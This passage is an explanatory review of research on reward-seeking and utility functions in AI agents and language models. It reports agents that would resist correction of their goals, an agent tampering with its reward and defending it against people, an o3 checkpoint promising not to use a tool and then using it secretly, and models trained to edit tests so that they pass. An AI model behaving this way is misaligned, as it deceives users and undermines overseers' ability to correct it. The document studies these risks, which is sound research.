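|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have then | 18 | 20 |
| By its present function, ignoring the effect on its own behaviour | 18 | 18 |
| By its present function, foreseeing the effect on its own behaviour | 18 | 0 |

The agent in the top row, which Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic, replaces its function. The agent in the middle row expects to go on cleaning whether or not it replaces its function, so it is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. The agent in the bottom row, which they call realistic, keeps its function. They prove that self-modification is harmless in their model only under the realistic rule.

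"Harmless" here means harmless according to the agent's current utility function. If that function is wrong and the designer wants to correct it, a realistic agent has the same reason to prevent the correction that it had for not changing the function.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

The delusion box is a thought experiment, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable enough agent would find something like it in the real world. They imagine a different box, whose screen shows a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as its reward.

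The agent has to learn what determines its reward, and its experience fits two hypotheses. The reward may be the number on the screen, as the designers intended, or the number the camera records. So far the two numbers have always been equal. The agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step and that the agent has 100 steps left. If the camera determines the reward, using the card raises the total from 60 to 100. If the screen determines it, trying the card wastes one step and loses 0.6. The experiment is worth trying if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 0.6/40.6, or about 1.5 per cent. The camera does determine the reward, so the experiment succeeds.

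From then on, the agent wants to keep the card in place. People might remove it, and the agent can always make interference slightly less likely by using more energy and materials to protect the camera. People need those resources too, for instance to grow food. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the outcome would probably be catastrophic.

They assume that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do and understands when an experiment is worth running. They also assume that it has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and that it gives up little by running the experiment. The last two assumptions are that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, and that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat weaker opponents in any contest it can win.

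Several of these assumptions are disputable. A system that learned about the world from human writing might find it far more natural that people reward good work than that they reward numbers on cards. But in the example, this bias would stop the agent from trying the card only if it pushed the probability of the camera hypothesis below 1.5 per cent, and a longer life would lower that threshold further. The final two assumptions leave out people's head start, which lets them watch the agent and limit what it controls while it is still weak. The horizon also makes a large difference. With two steps left, the card is worth trying only if the camera hypothesis has a probability above 43 per cent, and Cohen and colleagues list short-horizon agents among the approaches that might avoid the problem.

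The most basic objection is that trained systems may not be planners of this sort at all.

### Turner on what reward does in training

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, compares reinforcement learning to a form of utilitarianism in which an agent judges each act by the pleasure it brings. Roff writes that because the mathematics is about maximisation, an AI "will inevitably be seeking more and more rewards", a view that many people find natural.

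In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects the inference that an agent trained on reward therefore pursues reward. The training algorithm uses the formula for expected total reward to change a network, but it doesn't follow that the network represents reward, let alone pursues it. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whichever computations led to the rewarded action.

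Turner's example is a robot that people reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a description of a pattern the robot might learn, which is to run its grabbing routine when something that looks like rubbish is near the centre of view. The pattern doesn't refer to reward. Even if the robot later discovers that a button delivers its reward, and that pressing the button would make it press more often in future, it would have no reason to press it, because training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish rather than thoughts about reward.

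The arithmetic of a simple training method supports this. Suppose the network gives each action a score, and a higher score makes the action more probable. On average, one round of training changes the score in proportion to

probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward).

| Action | Reward | Probability, robot A | Change in score | Probability, robot B | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
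| Bin the rubbish | 1 | 0.6 | +0.24 | 0.6 | −0.36 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.39 | −0.62 |
| Press the reward button | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | +0.98 |

Robot A never presses the button that gives a huge reward, so that reward has no effect on training, and the robot gets better at binning rubbish. A reward maximiser that knew about the button would press it at once.

Robot B tries the button one time in a hundred, and pressing it soon replaces everything else it does. Whether training teaches a robot to press the button therefore depends on what the robot happens to try. Even robot B may learn only a habit of pressing that button, not a general desire for reward that would make it look for other buttons.

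Turner's argument shows that a trained network need not pursue reward, but it doesn't rule out that one could. If a network sometimes reasons about what will earn reward, and this improves its scores, training will strengthen that reasoning as it would any other useful computation. A language model trained on text about reinforcement learning has much more opportunity to reason this way than a small network trained to play a video game.

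### The coin game

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gave the best-known early example of a network that learned something other than what it was rewarded for. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, and rewarded them for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often avoided the obstacles skilfully but missed the coin and ran on to the end.

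In another of their games, agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was sensible. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use.

These agents were not pursuing the coin, so they were not pursuing reward either, since reward was available only at the coin. In the training levels, going to the coin and going right required the same moves, so both earned the same reward. Putting the coin in random places in even a few per cent of the training levels made the failures much rarer.

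Varying the training levels can distinguish an agent that pursues a coin from one that moves in a particular direction, but it can't easily distinguish an agent that does what the designer wants from one that does what the grader rewards. The grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, is present in every training level, so a model that correctly predicts the grader gets full marks however the level changes. Researchers therefore need to test the model after training, in a situation where what the designer wants differs from what the grader would reward.

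### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues devised a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. To measure it, they change those beliefs and see how much the behaviour changes.

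The researchers train the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that take the grader's preference for granted. If they simply stated the preference in the prompt, a capable model might not believe it or might recognise a test. The documents describe only what someone rewards or prefers, never how AI models respond, so they give the model no AI behaviour to imitate.

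In early trials they taught models about a single authority, and the results were ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and that users prefer the alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

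gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the grader wants the alternative).

The gap is positive for a reward-seeker and negative for a model that serves its users, since that model would use f less when the grader wants it. A rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues usually compare log odds instead of rates.

Most of the tests involve choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code. The tests put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European Union law, which serves as a control.

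To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided most with the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points for one feature of style. The user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, and point out that this version had still moved towards users compared with the original model. Their explanation is reasonable, but the method is still less well tested for users than for the other two authorities.

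### Results for o3 and for models that cheat

They then tested four checkpoints (saved copies) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew during the run. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints were not simply more obedient to whatever the documents described. The trend was strong on some tasks but weak or uncertain on others, including realistic programming exercises.

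In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
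|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A model loyal to OpenAI's leadership would have shown the reverse pattern. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, then reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It promised not to use the tool, then used it without telling the user.

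The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate even before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Most of the gap came from the copy that became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. A belief about the grader was therefore enough to stop a model that usually lied from lying. A similar difference between the checkpoints appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

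Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The training rewarded any program that passed its tests, and both models learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheats. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

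A model's actions are better evidence of what it pursues than its stated reasoning. In tests for reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so counting only the mentions would have missed some of the behaviour.

### What a grader-following model might want

The results count against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, that a trained network would rarely act with reward in mind. But they fit his account of how training works, since reasoning about the grader often precedes a high score. They also don't support Roff's claim of inevitability, because the tendency varied in strength between models, tasks and stages of a single run.

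Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model might follow its grader when writing code and rely on habits of pleasing people in ordinary conversation. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Other influences might also outweigh the grader, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, which the study didn't test against it.

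In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. Olmo may not seek reward, or its training may have been too different from o3's to produce the tendency. But the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result in a new model may be due to problems with the documents or the further training.

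The measurement also doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. One model might simply value the grader's approval. Another might want to keep its goals, and please the grader because a low score would lead to more training, which could change them. Both change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change, so both show the same gap. If the grader's verdict could no longer affect anything else, the first model should still try to please the grader, while the second would have no reason to. Testing this requires convincing a model that the verdict has no consequences.

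Even a model that wants reward for its own sake may not maximise it over a lifetime. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between AIs that want a high reward on the current episode, AIs that want each of their actions to be reinforced, and AIs that want to be deployed whatever their reward. Suppose a model can score 10 on today's task by cheating or 6 by working honestly, and only honest models get a second task, worth another 10. A model that cares only about the current episode cheats, while a lifetime reward maximiser works honestly for a total of 16. The tests on o3 offered no such trade-off between episodes, so they can't show whether o3 cares about reward beyond the current task.

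### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

Whether an agent seeks reward may depend on features of its training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* was published by Apollo Research in December 2026, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait, such as reasoning about the grader, more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

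For example, suppose a model gets 1,000 practice attempts, divided equally among its environments. It can learn a separate trick for each environment, which succeeds with probability n/(n + 20) after n attempts. Or it can learn to work out what the grader checks, which is harder and succeeds with probability n/(n + 200). Each trick works only in its own environment, but practice at working out what the grader checks may carry over to other environments.

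| Number of environments | Success with a separate trick for each | Success by working out the grader, if practice carries over | Success by working out the grader, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

With one environment, a trick specific to that environment scores higher than a general strategy, so training strengthens the trick. With more than ten, the general strategy scores higher, but only if practice carries over from one environment to another. Adding environments leaves less practice for each trick but doesn't improve the general strategy.

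An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar prediction with a simulated toy model. In the model, training on a variety of environments leads to reward-seeking if reasoning about reward improves scores on average and transfers between environments at least as well as specific skills do. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more environments it takes to make it dominant, and the relation is roughly linear on a log-log plot. Reward-seeking can also become dominant in a single environment if it starts with an advantage or improves fast enough to gain one.

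The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. In practice, a model that can't write the program gains little from knowing what the grader checks. One reader objected that if reward-seeking depends on specific skills in this way, training might improve those skills.

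Another objection is that reward-seeking is not the only strategy that works everywhere. The same reader noted that arithmetic also generalises well. Carefully doing what the user asked does too. If graders always reward what users want, training on varied tasks does not favour following the grader over following the user. The prediction is more worrying when graders make mistakes, because a model that follows the grader then scores higher than one that follows the user.

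The o3 results don't test the prediction, because the later checkpoints had both more training and more varied training. *Physics of RL* suggests starting with small experiments in which researchers control the important quantities. They would first train a language model to reason about its grader in a known share of attempts, and choose environments where this reasoning raises the score. By training on one environment at a time, they could measure how quickly the reasoning becomes more common and how far it spreads to the others. They would then train on larger sets of environments and check whether a lower starting share is enough for reward-seeking to take over.

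To test the newer prediction, researchers would have to give every model the same total amount of training. They could then give each model opposite beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and compare the resulting gaps in behaviour. The prediction would be wrong if reasoning about the grader improved scores and carried over between environments, but the gap did not grow with the number of environments. A second set of models, trained with graders that always match what users want, would show whether variety encourages reward-seeking in particular or any strategy that works in every environment.

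## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

The experiments on o3 tested whether a belief about reward changes what a model does. A different test, based on expected utility theory, requires no assumptions about how training works. Researchers can ask a language model to choose between outcomes and check whether any utility function fits its choices.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of 23 models from 2023 and 2024 fit a utility function. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B".

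### Fitting utilities to noisy answers

A language model may answer the same question differently when asked again, so in most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory doesn't include such frequencies, because its agent either prefers one option or is indifferent.

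To allow for noise, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent picks whichever outcome has the higher draw, so

probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A computer finds the means and standard deviations that best match the observed percentages. The mean then serves as the outcome's utility.

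Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, later applied the method to newer models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the fitted means were 2.05 for saving 60 people, 1.70 for saving 60 giant pandas and −2.21 for saving one cockroach. If each standard deviation were 0.5, the model would choose the people over the pandas with probability Φ(0.35/0.71), or about 0.69, and would almost never choose the cockroach over the people.

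Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, concentrating on outcomes with similar fitted means and few comparisons so far. They then checked whether the fitted utilities predicted the model's choices on pairs not used in the fitting, which is the real test. Unlike the utility function for Shah's twitching robot, a utility function tested this way can fail, because the researchers fix the outcomes in advance. If a model had tossed a coin once for every pair, the fitted utilities would predict its choices on the other pairs no better than chance.

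### Consistency and capability

Predictions on held-out pairs were more accurate for more capable models, as judged by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. These models were also more decisive and less likely to rank three outcomes in a circle. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

Choices between certain outcomes are weak evidence about *expected* utility, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries. If the fitted utilities are 1.2 for $100 and −0.6 for nothing, a coin flip between them should have a utility of 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The researchers estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, just as for any other outcome, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models. The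 same was true for events with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, where the model had to judge for itself which candidates were likely.

Some questions required a written answer instead of a letter, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is better evidence that the utilities describe something general, but the questions were hypothetical, so the answers did not bring about any of the outcomes.

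Language models' choices about delayed rewards fit the standard models less well. Mazeika and colleagues offered language models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum in 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve rather than an exponential one, and the hyperbolic curve fitted more capable models better. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can reverse its plans, as when someone joins a gym but never exercises. So more capable models looked more like expected utility maximisers, but less like agents that maximise an exponentially discounted total of reward. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, and the models may have learned the pattern from human writing.

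### Wording, option order and forced choice

Small changes in wording can alter a language model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with rephrased instructions and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long passages of unrelated programming work. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated throughout, but these checks covered only two closely related models.

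The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It consistently preferred $10,000 to the car, and the car to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They therefore average the results from the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50 per cent preference for each option. Averaging also made the fitted utilities predict other choices better, as one would expect if this interpretation is right.

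But a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it can't rank them, it might keep answering "A" over a wide range of sums, like the person who still can't choose between the egg and the album when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that can answer only "A" or "B" has no way to report a gap in its preferences.

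A forced answer may not express a preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) prints the reasoning of the open model Qwen3-8B when it could choose $20, $30 or "Indifferent". The model concluded that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI cannot receive money, but then answered "B", the $30.

### Testing the axioms separately

Tak and colleagues tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often than models that answered immediately. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, came close to maximising expected money when it reasoned first. It gambled when the average payout exceeded the sure sum, weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities and showed little loss aversion. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as most people do with Ellsberg's urn.

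When prompted to act as if they felt mild fear, models never gambled. A utility function fitted to a model's usual answers may therefore not fit its answers in a different role.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments. Each question gave the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios, and the model replied with a single letter. They read the probability of each letter from the network for the seven open models, and mostly sampled repeated answers for the other five. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most tests, corrected for any bias towards the first or second position.

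All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Rankings of three portfolios were transitive in 95.7 to 100 per cent of the relevant cases for the open models, at least 98.7 per cent for four of the others, and 85.7 per cent for the remaining model, Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which sounds like von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but is a different condition:

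| Condition | What happens to a third option, C | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Independence axiom | It becomes a possible result of both A and B, with the same probability | Which of the two the agent prefers |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | It joins A and B on the menu | The odds of choosing A over B |

Suppose a model chooses portfolio A 80 per cent of the time and portfolio B 20 per cent. When a third portfolio, C, is added, with a lower return and higher risk than either, the model chooses A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. The odds of A over B have fallen from 4:1 to 2:1, which violates the condition even though the model still chooses A most often. Buchanan and Foster score this twofold change as 2/(1 + 2) = 0.67, where a score of 1 means that the odds didn't change. The twelve models' average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. A score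 of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15.

An agent can satisfy the independence axiom without satisfying the condition on menus, and vice versa. Someone who makes the common Allais choices violates the axiom, but may never be swayed by an extra item on a menu. Another agent might maximise expected utility on every menu but use a different utility function when the menu has three items. The condition on menus comes from a particular theory of noisy choice, and even the Thurstonian model satisfies it only approximately. These failures therefore don't show that the models violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but they do show that the strength of a model's preference depends on what else is on offer. Utilities fitted to pairs may therefore predict choices from longer lists badly.

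Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much each model dislikes risk, using the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. It was positive for every model, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Given one portfolio with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, and another with 6 and 10, Qwen's values are 6.9 and 5.6, so it takes the riskier one. Ministral's are −1.4 and 4.4, so it takes the safer one. An investor who delegates the choice without stating a preference gets the model's attitude to risk.

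### Prices that do not add up

Transitive choices rank options, but many uses of utility also require knowing how much better one option is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' judgements about money are consistent with one another. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, descriptions of what a traveller or tenant wanted. Some questions asked for the most this person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Others described two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

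Suppose a language model estimates that a user would pay up to $400 for a flight priced at $220 and up to $500 for one priced at $360. The first flight is worth $180 more than its price and the second $140 more, so the second price would have to fall by $40 for the two to be equally good deals. If the model instead estimates that the second price could rise by $20 before the deals were equal, that differs from the first result by $60 and favors the second flight rather than the first.

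Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, in nine groups. The groups covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three user descriptions for each. They allowed each item any value and looked for values that would reproduce the average answers. Five models failed this test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The typical remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels.

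With so many repetitions, the test can detect errors too small to matter, so the size of the errors is more informative than the number of failures. Most of the errors for flights would rarely change a decision. But in 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking produced clear preferences for opposite offers. The test also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same however much the person has already spent.

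The models in this study were estimating what someone else wanted, so the results are weak evidence about any goals of their own. But they show that an engineer who fits a utility function to the prices a model gives in one format can't assume that it will match the model's answers in another. People's stated prices also vary with the form of the question, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether the models are less consistent than people.

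### An order that appears only after averaging

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the transitivity test to moral choices. Each question described violations of two of seven principles (21 possible pairs), such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical wellbeing, and asked which violation was morally worse. The researchers used six sets of stories and presented each set in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers for each of five models, or 60 in all.

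The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the models. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the more probable answer on every pair. All those answers had a probability of at least 0.9 in only 8 sets. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of several rankings, with the model using one or another at random. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking fitting 10 of its 12 sets.

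These figures conflict less than they seem to with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed circles. Seven principles make 35 triples, and a single circle is enough for a set to fail. If each triple independently had a 1 per cent chance of forming a circle, about 30 per cent of sets would fail, compared with the 40 per cent that did.

Option order had a more troubling effect. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two stories in every question changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as worst with the stories in one order and as second least bad with the order reversed. A slight bias towards the first option can rearrange a ranking when many answers are close to 50 per cent, but a model whose moral ranking depends on such a bias has only weak preferences between those principles.

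When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and these rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. A small example shows how this can happen:

| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X worse than Y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
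| Y worse than Z | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| X worse than Z | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In set 1, X is worse than Y, Y is worse than Z, and Z is worse than X. Set 2 has the same cycle in reverse. The average of the two sets ranks X worst, then Y, then Z, although neither set contains that ranking.

This doesn't refute the averaging in *Utility Engineering*, which combined two orders of the same question, not different stories. Averaging two orders is reasonable if position adds the same bias to every question. But it gives the preferences the model would have without that bias, while a user who asks once gets an answer that includes it. Wasson and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, which may have made the models less consistent, given what Tak and colleagues found about the axioms.

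### Offering a model what it prefers

All these tests ask a model to state or make a choice. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model will also work harder for an outcome it prefers. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes. These outcomes involved people of various religions or nationalities being saved from death, animals being saved, and political policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and type of outcome. Saving more members of a group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

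Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, with two versions of each. According to the prompt, the work was a competition entry, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking for one version and from the bottom third for the other. Three other language models compared the two versions without seeing the promised outcomes. They judged each pair in both orders, and the majority decided.

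In further experiments, the researchers kept the promised outcome the same but either added an appeal for the model's best effort or called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". They also compared promises to fund something harmful with a competition that had no sponsor. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first version named in each row, excluding ties.

| Versions compared | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | All |
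|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Appeal for effort or no appeal | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

Offering a preferred outcome clearly improved the work in none of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks. Asking for effort did so in 25, and the "world-class" label in 10. The judges declared ties in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons of high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. That left about 138 decisive comparisons per combination, so a combination needed a win rate of roughly 63 per cent to count as a clear improvement. A small effect could therefore go unnoticed in all 28. The overall average win rate is more informative, because its 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7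 to 53.6 per cent makes an important effect unlikely.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested several other explanations. Larger gaps in utility did not produce higher win rates, which counts against the explanation that the outcomes were too similar in value. The models were not already doing their best, since an appeal for effort easily beat an ordinary prompt. A preferred outcome won only 48.6 per cent of comparisons with that same prompt. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

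An appeal for effort also made failure reports about 66 words longer on average, with more concrete plans for preventing a repeat. A preferred outcome had no reliable effect on any feature the researchers measured.

### Why a consistent ranking may not motivate

Predicting 94.4 per cent of choices is consistent with finding no effect on effort. A model's choices between two outcomes can be predicted as long as it evaluates them consistently when asked, but its effort can be predicted from those evaluations only if they also affect what it does when its task is something else.

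The result still limits what one can infer from the fitted utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function applies to all of an agent's choices between lotteries over the outcomes, including how hard to work on an essay when a better essay gives a better chance of winning the prize. If a model maximised its fitted utility in everything it did, and could improve its essay without giving up much, it would work harder when the prize was an outcome it ranked highly. These models did not work harder, so their fitted utilities describe how they answer a type of question, not everything they do.

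A defender of the utilities could reply that the models did not believe the offer. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 0.25, and the outcome is worth 4 units more than nothing. The effort is then worth 1 unit to a model that is certain the sponsor is real, but only 0.01 to a model that gives this a 1 per cent chance, and even a slight reason to write less would outweigh that. The models did poorer work for harmful outcomes, so they did not ignore the sponsor altogether. But training to avoid assisting with harm could have caused this whether or not they believed that the harm would happen. The experiment did not measure what the models believed, unlike the o3 experiments, which tried to do so by training models on documents about their graders.

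Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a preference that looks misaligned is not necessarily a safety concern. This is a reasonable response to the fear that a model will secretly work towards whatever it ranks highest, but it is less reassuring when the model's task is to choose. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model with that ranking could do harm if a relief agency let it decide whom to help, even if promises about Japanese lives would not make it write better essays. Similarly, an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman summarise, found that models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.
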